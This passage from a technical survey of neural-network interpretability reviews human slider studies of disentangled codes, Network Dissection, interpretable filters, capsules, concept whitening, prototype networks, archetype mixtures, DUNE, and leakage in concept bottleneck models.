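which is the same formula and the same number. With more factors, or when LIME disagrees with the classifiers' own importances, the measures can differ, but they still ask nearly the same question about the same classifiers.

No people took part in the study. The classifiers were built from decision trees, which can learn scrambled values, so code B in the table above could do well on both measures. All the codes had low disentanglement, between about 0.11 and 0.30, so the result is weak evidence about well-disentangled ones. Dervishaj and colleagues note that an interpretable code doesn't make the whole recommender interpretable.

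### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested people's understanding directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, and knew of no earlier work that had compared disentanglement measures with human understanding. In their task, a person sees two pictures from the same generator and has to make one match the other by moving sliders, one for each latent dimension. The picture changes as the person moves a slider. Ross and colleagues expected people who knew what the sliders meant to set them quickly and others to have to search.

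On dSprites, the pictures had to agree by at least 90 percent, and the screen showed the current percentage throughout. Two sprites of 200 white pixels each would just pass if 180 pixels overlapped, because the total difference would be 40 out of 400. People could skip a target after 30 seconds of active effort.

Ross and colleagues used dSprites and a dataset called Sinelines, in which each curve is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. Its five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. The researchers compared three generators with five sliders each: the decoder of a plain autoencoder, the decoder of a variational autoencoder, and a generator whose sliders were the true factors.

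They recruited 90 people for these two datasets through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but only 30 of them did the slider task, 15 on each dataset. (The others did an easier task, described below.) Each person worked with all three generators in random order and had five targets for each. These are the average results, with difficulty as the participants rated it from 1 to 7:

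| Data | Generator | DCI disentanglement | Share of targets matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

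People did better with more disentangled codes on both datasets. Because Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, they set a strict significance threshold. The differences in matched targets between the plain autoencoder and the true factors passed it easily, but those involving the variational autoencoder did not. Even with the true factors, people failed to match a quarter of the dSprites targets.

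The variational autoencoder had the same DCI score on both datasets, but people found it almost as hard as the plain autoencoder on dSprites and about as easy as the true factors on Sinelines. Ross and colleagues also had three graduate students think aloud as they worked, and the students' comments suggest a reason. On dSprites, one student was confused by two sliders that each moved the sprite diagonally, mixing horizontal and vertical position. On Sinelines, another quickly found separate sliders for slope and height. The average score doesn't show which factors remain mixed, and this may matter a lot to someone using the sliders.

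### Why guessing one dimension at a time failed

The other 60 workers did a simpler task, modelled on common tests of classifiers. They saw a picture and had to say whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. For help, half saw example pictures for each level, and half saw rows of pictures in which only that dimension changed.

Workers' accuracy on this task did not reliably distinguish the generators. On Sinelines, with example pictures, workers were right 81 percent of the time for the plain autoencoder and 65 percent for the true factors, the reverse of the expected order. Guessing would give 33 percent. On dSprites, the order was as expected, with 61 percent for the plain autoencoder and 75 percent for the true factors. No difference on either dataset passed the strict threshold.

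One reason is that people could answer without understanding the dimension. In the think-aloud sessions, they looked for the most similar example, which one participant called "blind trust" in "visual matching". On Sinelines, the plain autoencoder's examples for "low" and "high" had so little variety that matching was sometimes very easy.

The true factors could also be hard to judge from still pictures. A rotation near zero looks almost the same as one near a full turn, although the first counts as low and the second as high, so workers' accuracy on rotation fell to about the level of guessing. The layout of the pictures in rows also affected accuracy. Workers had trouble with horizontal position, where the sprite moved along the row, but were almost perfect on vertical position.

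Asking people whether they understood the dimensions would not have distinguished the plain autoencoder from the true factors. When workers saw example pictures from dSprites, their average agreement that a dimension made sense was 3.9 out of 5 for the autoencoder and 3.8 for the true factors.

### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used the slider task on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose true factors nobody knows. A further 105 workers took part, 15 for each of seven networks, and each worked with only one network and seven targets. The required agreement was 75 percent. For networks with five continuous dimensions, these were the average shares of targets matched:

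| Network | Share of targets matched |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.38 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 0.73 |

The semi-supervised network received the digit labels during training and had an extra control for choosing the digit, a row of unlabelled buttons. This seems to have helped people a great deal. When ten students thought aloud while using the plain autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised network, all of them commented on being able to choose the digit. The best result therefore depended partly on a concept that people had supplied. Even without labels, though, the β-TCVAE did better than the plain autoencoder, while the ordinary variational autoencoder did hardly any better than the plain one.

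The students could also write names next to the sliders. Of the five who used five-dimensional codes, only one named any dimension of the plain autoencoder, but all five named at least one dimension of each of the other two networks. For the semi-supervised network, the names often agreed, as when students called one dimension "Rotation", "rotate" and "LR Skew". But the names for another dimension, "up", "Widthish" and "paint white", had little in common. Several names for the β-TCVAE's dimensions were sequences of digits, such as "3-5-6", so those sliders apparently changed which digit appeared. No student claimed to understand even the semi-supervised network completely.

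Agreement can be low even when people choose from only a few categories. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) asked people whether dimensions extracted from vision networks reflected meaning, visual properties, both or neither. About eight people judged each dimension, and on average they agreed with the majority 65 percent of the time. When they disagreed about a visual dimension, they most often chose "neither", perhaps because subtle textures can look like nothing in particular. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) showed 12 participants 30 images for each dimension and let them propose up to five labels of their own. Such tests can show that people have a name for a dimension, but researchers need a task like the one with sliders to learn whether the name helps people predict the network's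 behavior.

### Smaller search spaces and longer codes

People may also match more targets simply because a network can produce fewer different pictures. On MNIST, the plain autoencoder reconstructed digits most accurately, with an error of 15.5 against 25.4 for the β-TCVAE. It can therefore probably produce a wider variety of pictures, so someone moving its sliders at random is less likely to match the target.

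Ross and colleagues accept that this may have played some part. They reply that people did better with the semi-supervised network than with the β-TCVAE, even though the semi-supervised network had a lower error (20.8 against 25.4) and so a larger space to search. On Sinelines, people did best with the generator that had the true factors, which could reproduce every curve exactly. They also found that people who understood the sliders set them in a single pass, while the others moved each slider until the percentage stopped rising.

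This is a good reply to the claim that the size of the search space explains everything, but it is weaker for particular comparisons. On dSprites, the reconstruction errors were 6.5 for the plain autoencoder, 8.1 for the variational autoencoder and 8.9 for the generator with the true factors. People's success followed the same order. The gap between the β-TCVAE and the plain autoencoder on MNIST could also be partly due to the smaller space.

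When the number of continuous dimensions rose from five to ten, the average share of matched targets fell from 0.38 to 0.35 for the plain autoencoder and from 0.73 to 0.71 for the semi-supervised network. But Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who hadn't matched at least one of the seven digits. That left only 42 percent of those who tried the ten-dimensional plain autoencoder, compared with 88 percent for the ten-dimensional semi-supervised network. If the excluded people count as having matched nothing, the ten-dimensional averages drop to about 0.15 and 0.62. Longer codes also felt harder to understand. The students' average agreement that they knew what many of the semi-supervised network's dimensions meant fell from 3.6 out of 5 with five dimensions to 2.4 with ten.

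*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), a larger study of the number of sliders, came to a similar conclusion. Its 138 participants recreated faces with one to ten sliders. The study hid the remaining distance to the target, because some participants in Ross and colleagues' study had watched only that number and ignored what the sliders meant. Each added slider lowered the odds of a higher interpretability rating by about a third and increased the number of actions by about 19 percent. Dang and colleagues found that the task could become hard with as few as five to ten sliders, and they recommend showing at most three to five. However, everyone did the tasks in order of increasing slider count, so tiredness may explain part of the decline.

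Small preview pictures along each slider reduced the number of actions people took but did not make them measurably faster or more accurate. The pictures also weren't always enough to show what a slider did. When Dang and colleagues asked for suggested improvements, 35 percent of those who replied wanted labels on the sliders.

*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task with 15 students and a generator of wildlife photographs. It compared eight sliders that applied to all images with picture grids for eight directions chosen separately for each neighbourhood of similar images. The students were about equally accurate with both, but the grids took more actions and time.

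Both of these later studies used principal component analysis to take the main directions of variation from an existing generator. Neither compared a disentangled network with an entangled one, so they offer only indirect evidence about disentanglement. Still, the students found both of Li and colleagues' interfaces slightly opaque, especially where one slider changed several features of an animal at once or two sliders had overlapping effects, and these complaints fit the results of Ross and colleagues.

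## Image classifiers with units trained to stand for parts and concepts

The sliders in those studies controlled networks that generate pictures. A classifier instead assigns a label, so its explanation has to cover what the network detected in a photograph and how that led to the label. Some of this may be readable even in a network that wasn't designed to explain itself. For example, one network trained only to name the kind of place in a photograph had a unit that responded to table lamps.

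### Matching a unit to a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned such observations into an automatic test. They assembled images in which every pixel has labels for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The test then treats each unit as a detector for every concept:

1. Run the network on all the images and find the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions.
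2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the regions above that level.
3. Divide the number of pixels that are in both the marked regions and the concept by the number that are in either.

If the result is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. This threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit marks a million pixels across the dataset, the concept covers a million, and 80,000 pixels are in both. The result is 80,000 / 1,920,000, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a detector even though 92 percent of the pixels it marks lie outside the concept.

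To test the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For units in the last convolutional layer that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts match individual units in particular or would match any direction in the layer's output just as well. They applied a random rotation to the outputs of 256 units, so that each new output mixed all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, every prediction stays the same, so a network can classify just as well with far fewer matching units.

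A unit that matches a concept also may not contribute to the prediction, just as a classifier can ignore part of a disentangled code. If all the outgoing weights of a unit that marks grass are zero, the unit has no effect on any label, but it scores just as high in the test because the score depends only on the images and the unit's activations. The weights might also be nonzero but have effects that cancel out in later layers. Disabling the unit and rerunning the classifier would reveal either case.

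### Tying each filter to one object part

In an ordinary classifier, a filter in a late layer may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) added a training objective that pushes each filter to respond to a single part, without part labels.

A filter produces an $n \times n$ map of activations. Zhang and colleagues prepare one template for each position $\mu$ on the map, with the values

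$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{|i-\mu_1| + |j-\mu_2|}{n},\ -1\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant and $\beta$ is 4. On a map 12 positions wide, the template is $\tau$ at its centre, two thirds of that one step away, zero three steps away and $-\tau$ from six steps onwards. For each photograph, the network finds the filter's strongest activation, multiplies the map by the template centred there and sets negative results to zero. Activations three or more steps from the peak therefore never reach the next layer.

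The extra objective rewards maps that fit the templates. Each filter belongs to the category whose images activate it most. Its map should have a single compact peak for images in that category and fit a template that is negative everywhere for all others, meaning the filter should not activate. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) adds that the same part should activate the filter in every image.

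To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues used the overlap score from *Network Dissection* with a stricter threshold of 0.2. For each filter they took the annotated part that it matched most often and recorded the share of images with a match. These are the averages for networks that each recognise one of six animals:

| Network | Ordinary training | With the filter objective |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.35 | 0.65 |
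| VGG-M | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| VGG-S | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The improvement is large, but part of it may come from the templates, which remove stray activations before scoring. Even in the best network, a filter failed to match its best part in almost a quarter of the images.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When VGG-16 had to recognise a single kind of animal, its accuracy across the three datasets fell from 98.6–98.9 percent to 95.4–96.7 percent. When networks had to distinguish six animals, accuracy rose from 81.9 to 88.0 percent for VGG-M and from 89.7 to 91.6 percent for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make the rest easier to learn, but the additional convolutional layer in their modified networks may also have helped. These 2017 results don't cover residual networks such as ResNet, which Zhang and colleagues left out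 because shortcut connections mix the outputs of different filters.

The explanation is meant to show which object parts the network has learned to detect, most of which were parts of heads. It covers only the top convolutional layers. The fully connected layers above them are as opaque as before, so a user can see that a filter responded to a head but not how much that response contributed to the classification "cat". The filters are also unnamed, so someone has to look at the marked regions and name them.

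### Capsules that agree on a whole

A filter reports only how strongly a part is present. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, wanted a network to represent the part's properties as well, so they grouped units into capsules. The outputs of a capsule form a vector. Its length stands for the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction stands for properties such as size and slant. A fixed function turns a capsule's total input $s$ into an output $v$ that is shorter than 1 and points the same way:

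$$v = \frac{\|s\|^2}{1+\|s\|^2}\,\frac{s}{\|s\|}$$

Sabour and colleagues built a network for handwritten digits with 1,152 low-level capsules of eight numbers each and ten digit capsules of 16 numbers each. Each low-level capsule multiplies its output by learned matrices to predict each digit capsule's vector. At first, it divides its influence equally among the ten digit capsules. When its prediction for a digit capsule points the same way as that capsule's output, that capsule's share grows and the other shares shrink. The researchers call this routing by agreement and recommend three rounds.

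In an invented example of this effect, two low-level capsules both predict (1, 0) for digit A, but for digit B one predicts (0, 1) and the other (0, −1). In the first round, each capsule gives A and B equal shares of 0.5. The input to A is then (1, 0) and its output has length 0.5, while the predictions for B cancel. Both capsules raise their share for A to 0.62 in the second round and 0.75 in the third. The length of A's output grows to 0.61 and then 0.69, while B's stays at zero.

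Sabour and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw each digit from its capsule, then changed one of the capsule's 16 numbers at a time to see what each represents. One number almost always controlled the digit's width. Some controlled a detail, such as the size of the loop in a 6, and others mixed several properties, such as scale with thickness, so the capsules are only partly disentangled.

A larger problem with using these properties as explanations is that the label depends only on the length of each digit capsule's vector. A wide 4 and a narrow 4 with vectors of the same length get the same score. The properties encoded in the vector's direction describe the digit, but they don't explain why the network assigned that label. The routing shares come closer to explaining the decision, since they record which low-level capsules contributed to which digit. But nobody has named the 1,152 low-level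 capsules, and Sabour and colleagues compare routing to attention, which can be a poor guide to what affected a decision.

Capsule networks improved accuracy on simple images. In 2017, a capsule network misclassified 0.25 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39 percent for a conventional network with more than four times as many parameters. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the error rate was 5.2 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for a conventional network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6 percent, roughly what conventional networks had achieved when first applied to it. Sabour and colleagues explain that capsules work best when they can account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds of photographs vary too much for that.

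### Rotating a layer's axes onto named concepts

Once training is over, people have to name the filters and capsules. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) instead named the concepts before training. They collected example images for each concept, such as cropped photographs of airplanes and beds, and trained one layer to give each concept its own axis. The examples can come from a different dataset from the one used for the main task.

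The layer first whitens its code. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so the labelled examples have to determine which rotation is right. If $\bar z_j$ is the average whitened code of the examples for concept $j$, training looks for perpendicular axes $q_j$ of length 1 that maximise

$$\sum_{j} q_j^{\top} \bar z_j$$

Training alternates between the main task and this objective, with one update of the axes after every 20 batches of images.

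The axes have to be perpendicular even if the concepts' average codes are not. Suppose the average airplane has the code (1, 0) and the average bed has the code (0.6, 0.8). The best axes are then about (0.95, −0.32) for airplanes and (0.32, 0.95) for beds. Each concept scores 0.95 on its own axis and 0.32 on the other, so the typical bed registers slightly as an airplane.

The trained networks separated the concepts well. With seven concepts, the average similarity between codes of different concepts was 0.05, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with about 0.74 in an ordinary network. Simply adding an objective that rewards correct classification of the concepts did not separate them well. The modified networks also had nearly the same accuracy as the originals. On a dataset with 365 kinds of places, ResNet-18 fell from 54.5 to 53.9 percent and ResNet-50 rose from 54.7 to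 54.9 percent, after one additional pass through the training data.

What an axis represents depends on how much the layers below it can compute. When Chen, Bei and Rudin whitened the 16th layer of ResNet-18, the ten images with the highest values on each axis all showed the right concept. When they whitened the second layer, the "airplane" axis picked out white or grey objects on a blue background, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis. The name "airplane" would therefore mislead anyone who didn't also look at the images, which show what the early layer uses in place of airplanes.

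Chen, Bei and Rudin say that their method "only enlightens what the network is doing" and doesn't provide full understanding. It names a few axes in one layer, and later layers can freely use the rest. A concept bottleneck, by contrast, is meant to pass the whole prediction through named concepts.

### Scoring an image against prototypes

An explanation can also show examples instead of naming concepts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. It works in four steps:

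1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors.
2. The prototype layer computes the squared distance $d^2$ from each of the 49 vectors to each prototype and converts it into a similarity, $\ln\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity anywhere on the grid.
4. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

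If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69.

The network has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. During training, one objective pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. The network then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph of its species, so a user can see where the prototype came from. A final step reduces most of the weights between prototypes and other species to nearly zero, so the score for a species depends mainly on its own ten prototypes.

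For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the explanation shows the bird's head next to the head of a training bird, with a similarity of 6.5, and the wing next to another wing, with a similarity of 4.4. Chen and colleagues emphasise that such explanations are "actually used during classification". The claim holds for the last two steps, because the weighted similarities add up exactly to the score. Those steps meet the first section's criteria of nativeness and agreement, and the full list of similarities covers the score completely.

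The explanation doesn't cover the convolutional layers, which determine whether two patches have similar vectors. It therefore doesn't show whether the network matched two heads for their shape or markings, which is what a user naturally assumes on seeing them side by side.

ProtoPNet's accuracy, compared with the same networks without prototypes, ranged from 3.5 points lower with ResNet-152 (78.0 against 81.5 percent) to 2.9 points higher with VGG-19 (78.0 against 75.1 percent). Chen and colleagues added the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8 percent, close to the best classifiers of the time, but a full explanation then involves up to 6,000 prototypes.

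### Similar to the network and similar to people

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that ProtoPNet gives patches a high similarity if, and only if, they look alike to people. They trained ProtoPNets on the same bird photographs with three different sets of convolutional layers.

In the first experiment, the researchers searched for noise that would make the network find a prototype in the wrong place. They limited the change to 8 levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale, too little for people to see. In one example, the network had matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head. With the noise, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach with even higher similarity, and it still predicted the correct species.

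Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this on 200 correctly classified photographs per network. They counted a success if they could move at least one of the five most similar prototypes. They also tried adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images:

| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Photographs with a moved prototype (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8 | 99.5 |
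| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

The remedy cut the attack's success rate by more than half but lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The attack counted as a success if it moved one prototype out of five, which is a generous criterion, and ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to mislead the network. The experiment mainly shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a resemblance that people can see.

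In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces, and trained new networks. This is closer to what might happen in practice, since images for different classes could accidentally differ in this way if they came from different sources. The ResNet-18 version was right on 80.2 percent of test photographs compressed in the same way, but on only 44.8 percent of the original test photographs. The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, so accuracy on those must have fallen by about 71 percentage points.

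The network evidently relied on the compression to recognise these species, but the explanations still showed matching heads and wings, with no sign of the compression. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the similarities dropped sharply, although the photographs looked almost the same. The prototypes with the highest similarities also changed, so the explanation differed in content as well as strength.

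The remedy here took much less work. When each training photograph, whatever its species, had a 50 percent chance of being compressed, ResNet-18 correctly classified 76.3 percent of the original test photographs and 74.7 percent of the partly compressed ones. The similarities became less erratic, though compression still affected them. This remedy works only if researchers suspect compression, and a hospital's scans could differ in ways nobody has thought of.

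In both experiments, the similarities still added up to the score, so the explanation stayed faithful to the network's final steps. The interpretation was wrong, because "this head looks like that head" misdescribes a similarity that depends on compression. Hoffmann and colleagues note that such faults are easy to notice in pictures of birds but harder in medical images. People may trust an explanation even when its faults are visible, since participants in the HIVE study found most explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

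*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a further explanation to each prototype after ProtoPNet has learned it. This addresses the right gap, but ProtoPNet does not use the added explanation to classify images, so its faithfulness must be tested separately.

### A guarantee that starts halfway

Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, describe every image, or every region of it, as a mixture of learned extremes called archetypes. After a chosen layer, the network replaces the code with the nearest point that it can write as

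$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k a_k, \qquad s_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k} s_k = 1$$

where the $a_k$ are the archetypes and the $s_k$ are the shares of the mixture. The possible mixtures fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and the archetypes at its corners. Later layers receive only $r$, so any information that the mixture can't express is lost to them. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, the archetypes don't belong to particular classes. To show what an archetype stands for, Wedenborg and colleagues display the training images closest to it.

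They say that this design gives a "principled guarantee" that the explanations reflect how the network actually makes its decisions. This is easy to check for the step from the mixture to the prediction when the remaining computation is linear, as in their networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Suppose an image is 75 percent one archetype and 25 percent another. The first archetype alone would put the score for "snake" 6 points above the score for "lizard", and the second alone would put it 2 points below. For the mixture, the "snake" score is then $0.75 \times 6 - 0.25 \times 2 = 4$ points higher. Removing the first archetype and scaling the second up to 100 percent has to change this difference to −2.

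When nonlinear layers follow, the shares still accurately describe what those layers receive, but they don't show what the layers do with it. Wedenborg and colleagues acknowledge this and test it by removing the archetype with the largest share, rescaling the rest, and comparing the effect with that of removing an archetype at random. In their smaller image classifiers, removing the one with the largest share changed more predictions.

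This is weak evidence, because almost any code of this kind would pass. If the shares are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, removing the first gives 0, 0.80 and 0.20, which is a very different mixture. Removing the third gives 0.92, 0.08 and 0, which is nearly the same. The larger change in the code will usually change more predictions, whatever the archetypes stand for. In a stricter test, someone would use the explanation to predict the new label before the archetype is removed.

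The guarantee also doesn't cover the layers below the mixture, where ProtoPNet's explanations went wrong. If the training images for half the classes were compressed, an archetype could represent compression even though its closest training images just showed birds. Wedenborg and colleagues judged the archetypes by displaying examples and did not ask users what they understood from them.

The loss in accuracy was small to moderate. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, a network with 128 archetypes was right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent without them, and doubling the number of archetypes raised this only to 78.9 percent. On three sets of medical images, using 25 archetypes lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points. On CIFAR-10, adding ten archetypes to a finished network left its accuracy at about 94.5 percent. Its error rate, about 5.5 percent, was roughly half that of the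 capsule networks of 2017.

### Splitting units after training

All of these designs change the network's computation to make it readable. DUNE (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a trained network and splits its polysemantic units without changing any output.

For each unit, DUNE collects the image regions that activate it most strongly and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to those activations. Regions that show different things tend to activate the unit through different inputs, so DUNE groups the regions by their pattern of contributions. It then creates one subunit per group and divides the original unit's incoming weights among the subunits. If an input matters clearly more for some groups than for the rest, the subunits for those groups receive its whole weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share the weight equally.

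In an invented example, a unit responds to both dogs and violins, with weights of 2 from a fur detector, 3 from a string detector and 1 from an edge detector. DUNE might split this unit into a dog subunit with weights 2, 0 and 0.5 and a violin subunit with weights 0, 3 and 0.5. If a photograph of a dog activates the fur detector at 1, the string detector at 0 and the edge detector at 1, the subunits' activations are 2.5 and 0.5. The next layer receives their sum, 3, which is also the original unit's activation.

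Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on DINOv2, a large vision network, and compared it with sparse autoencoders and other methods that rebuild a layer's code from separate features. The network's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.3 percent with DUNE, while most of the alternatives lowered it by 1.4 to 6.7 points. One measure of similarity among the images that most activate a unit rose from 36 for the original units to 65 for the subunits, while the best alternative reached 57. DUNE came second when language models that can read images ranked the methods by how coherent their units were.

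The exact sum is no evidence that the subunits are meaningful, because any division of the weights gives the same sum. Two subunits that each had the weights 1, 1.5 and 0.5 would also add up to the original unit, but each would respond to both dogs and violins. The later layers receive the same sum in either case, so the network's predictions can't show which division is right. The case for DUNE's division therefore depends on how coherent the subunits are, which Bağcı and colleagues measured without asking people, and on what happens when someone intervenes on them.

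They tested interventions on a model that captions photographs. To remove a cake from a caption, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake, found the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes", and suppressed them. They then checked whether the new caption left out the cake and kept everything else. At several rates of successful removal, suppressing DUNE's subunits kept more of the other objects in the caption than suppressing the original units or the features of four sparse autoencoders.

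DUNE leaves a user with many more units to understand, and it treats each original unit separately, so several subunits may stand for the same concept. Most subunits are also active to some degree on any image, some with negative values. A built-in design can limit the number of parts a user has to read, as the mixture of archetypes does, but only by changing the network.

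## Concept bottlenecks and the hidden information in concept values

A concept bottleneck limits what a user has to read by sending the whole prediction through a list of concepts that people chose before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this older idea into a simple recipe for almost any network. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept and train each unit to match human labels for its concept. A function $g$ then maps the image $x$ to concept values $\hat c$, and a function $f$ maps those values to the final label:

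$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

They built two networks this way. One grades the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other identifies 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wings are black. Every training image needs concept labels, but the trained network predicts the concepts itself.

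### Two losses and three ways to train

The task loss $L_Y$ measures the error in the final label, and the concept loss $L_C$ measures the errors in the concept values. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and fits $f$ to the true concepts, so $f$ never encounters predicted concepts until the network is in use.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the values that $g$ produces.
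- Joint training fits both functions at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda L_C$.

If $\lambda$ is close to 0, joint training produces an ordinary network that ignores the concepts. If $\lambda$ is very large, it resembles sequential training. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for X-rays and 0.01 for birds, with these results:

| Training | Error in X-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Wrong bird species (%) |
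|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck thus did not worsen performance on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by 2 to 7 points. The concept values were also accurate. On birds, about 3 percent of them were wrong, compared with 9 percent when Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read the same concepts from an ordinary network.

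Concepts can also make a network less dependent on accidental cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the test birds, while the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2 percent. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds and the background predicts it poorly.

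### Correcting concepts by hand

In the bird network, $f$ is a single linear layer, so the score for a species is a weighted sum of concept values and a user can see what each value contributes. In the X-ray network, $f$ has three layers, which makes it harder to interpret, but a user can still change one of its ten inputs and see how the grade changes. In both networks, $g$ is a large image network, and nothing in the design explains why it detected a particular concept, such as a bone spur.

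A radiologist who notices that a predicted bone spur is only a flaw in the image can overwrite that value and run $f$ again. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two concepts lowered the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the best results, presumably because it trains $f$ on true concepts. Corrections also improved the results for birds, but that simulation assumed that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

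When Koh and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.01 for X-rays, correcting the predicted concepts to their true values slightly increased the error. Corrections helped less when $f$ was linear, even though the network was about as accurate before them. Koh and colleagues had no explanation for this. A user who wants a formula simple enough to read may therefore get a network that benefits less from corrections.

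### Two striped birds

A likely reason for the harmful corrections is leakage, the extra information that a concept's value can carry beyond its name. Suppose a network has only one concept, "striped", and has to distinguish species A from species B, both of which are striped. It outputs 0.95 for every photograph of A and 0.85 for every photograph of B. Both values correctly indicate stripes. The final layer has a weight of 20 and a bias of −18, and it chooses A when the score is positive:

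$$\text{A: } 20 \times 0.95 - 18 = +1 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 20 \times 0.85 - 18 = -1$$

The network identifies every bird, although stripes can't distinguish the two species. If a user sets both values to 1, the true value, both scores become +2 and the network classifies every B as an A.

In the first section's terms, this explanation has nativeness (the value is part of the computation), agreement (the formula predicts exactly what the correction will do) and full coverage (nothing else contributes to the score). But the interpretation is wrong, because "striped" describes only part of what the value encodes. The explanation also lacks validity, because the final layer never received a 1 during training.

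*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In concept-task leakage, the values carry more information about the final label than the true concepts do. If species A and B are equally common, the true concept carries 0 bits about the species here and the value carries 1 bit. In interconcept leakage, a value carries extra information about other concepts. For example, if only species B had a long beak, the value for "striped" would also reveal beak length.

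### Tests with missing and irrelevant concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by jointly training X-ray networks with only one concept each and comparing them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The predictor's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The networks' error was between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts, so the single concept value they produced had evidently become an estimate of the grade itself.

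Sequential and independent training gave errors much closer to those obtained with the true values. For the tenth concept, the errors were 0.75 and 0.79 respectively, compared with 0.80 for the true value and 0.44 for joint training. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. But even independently trained networks did slightly better than the true value for six of the ten concepts, perhaps because a value between two steps on a concept's scale is more informative than a whole number.

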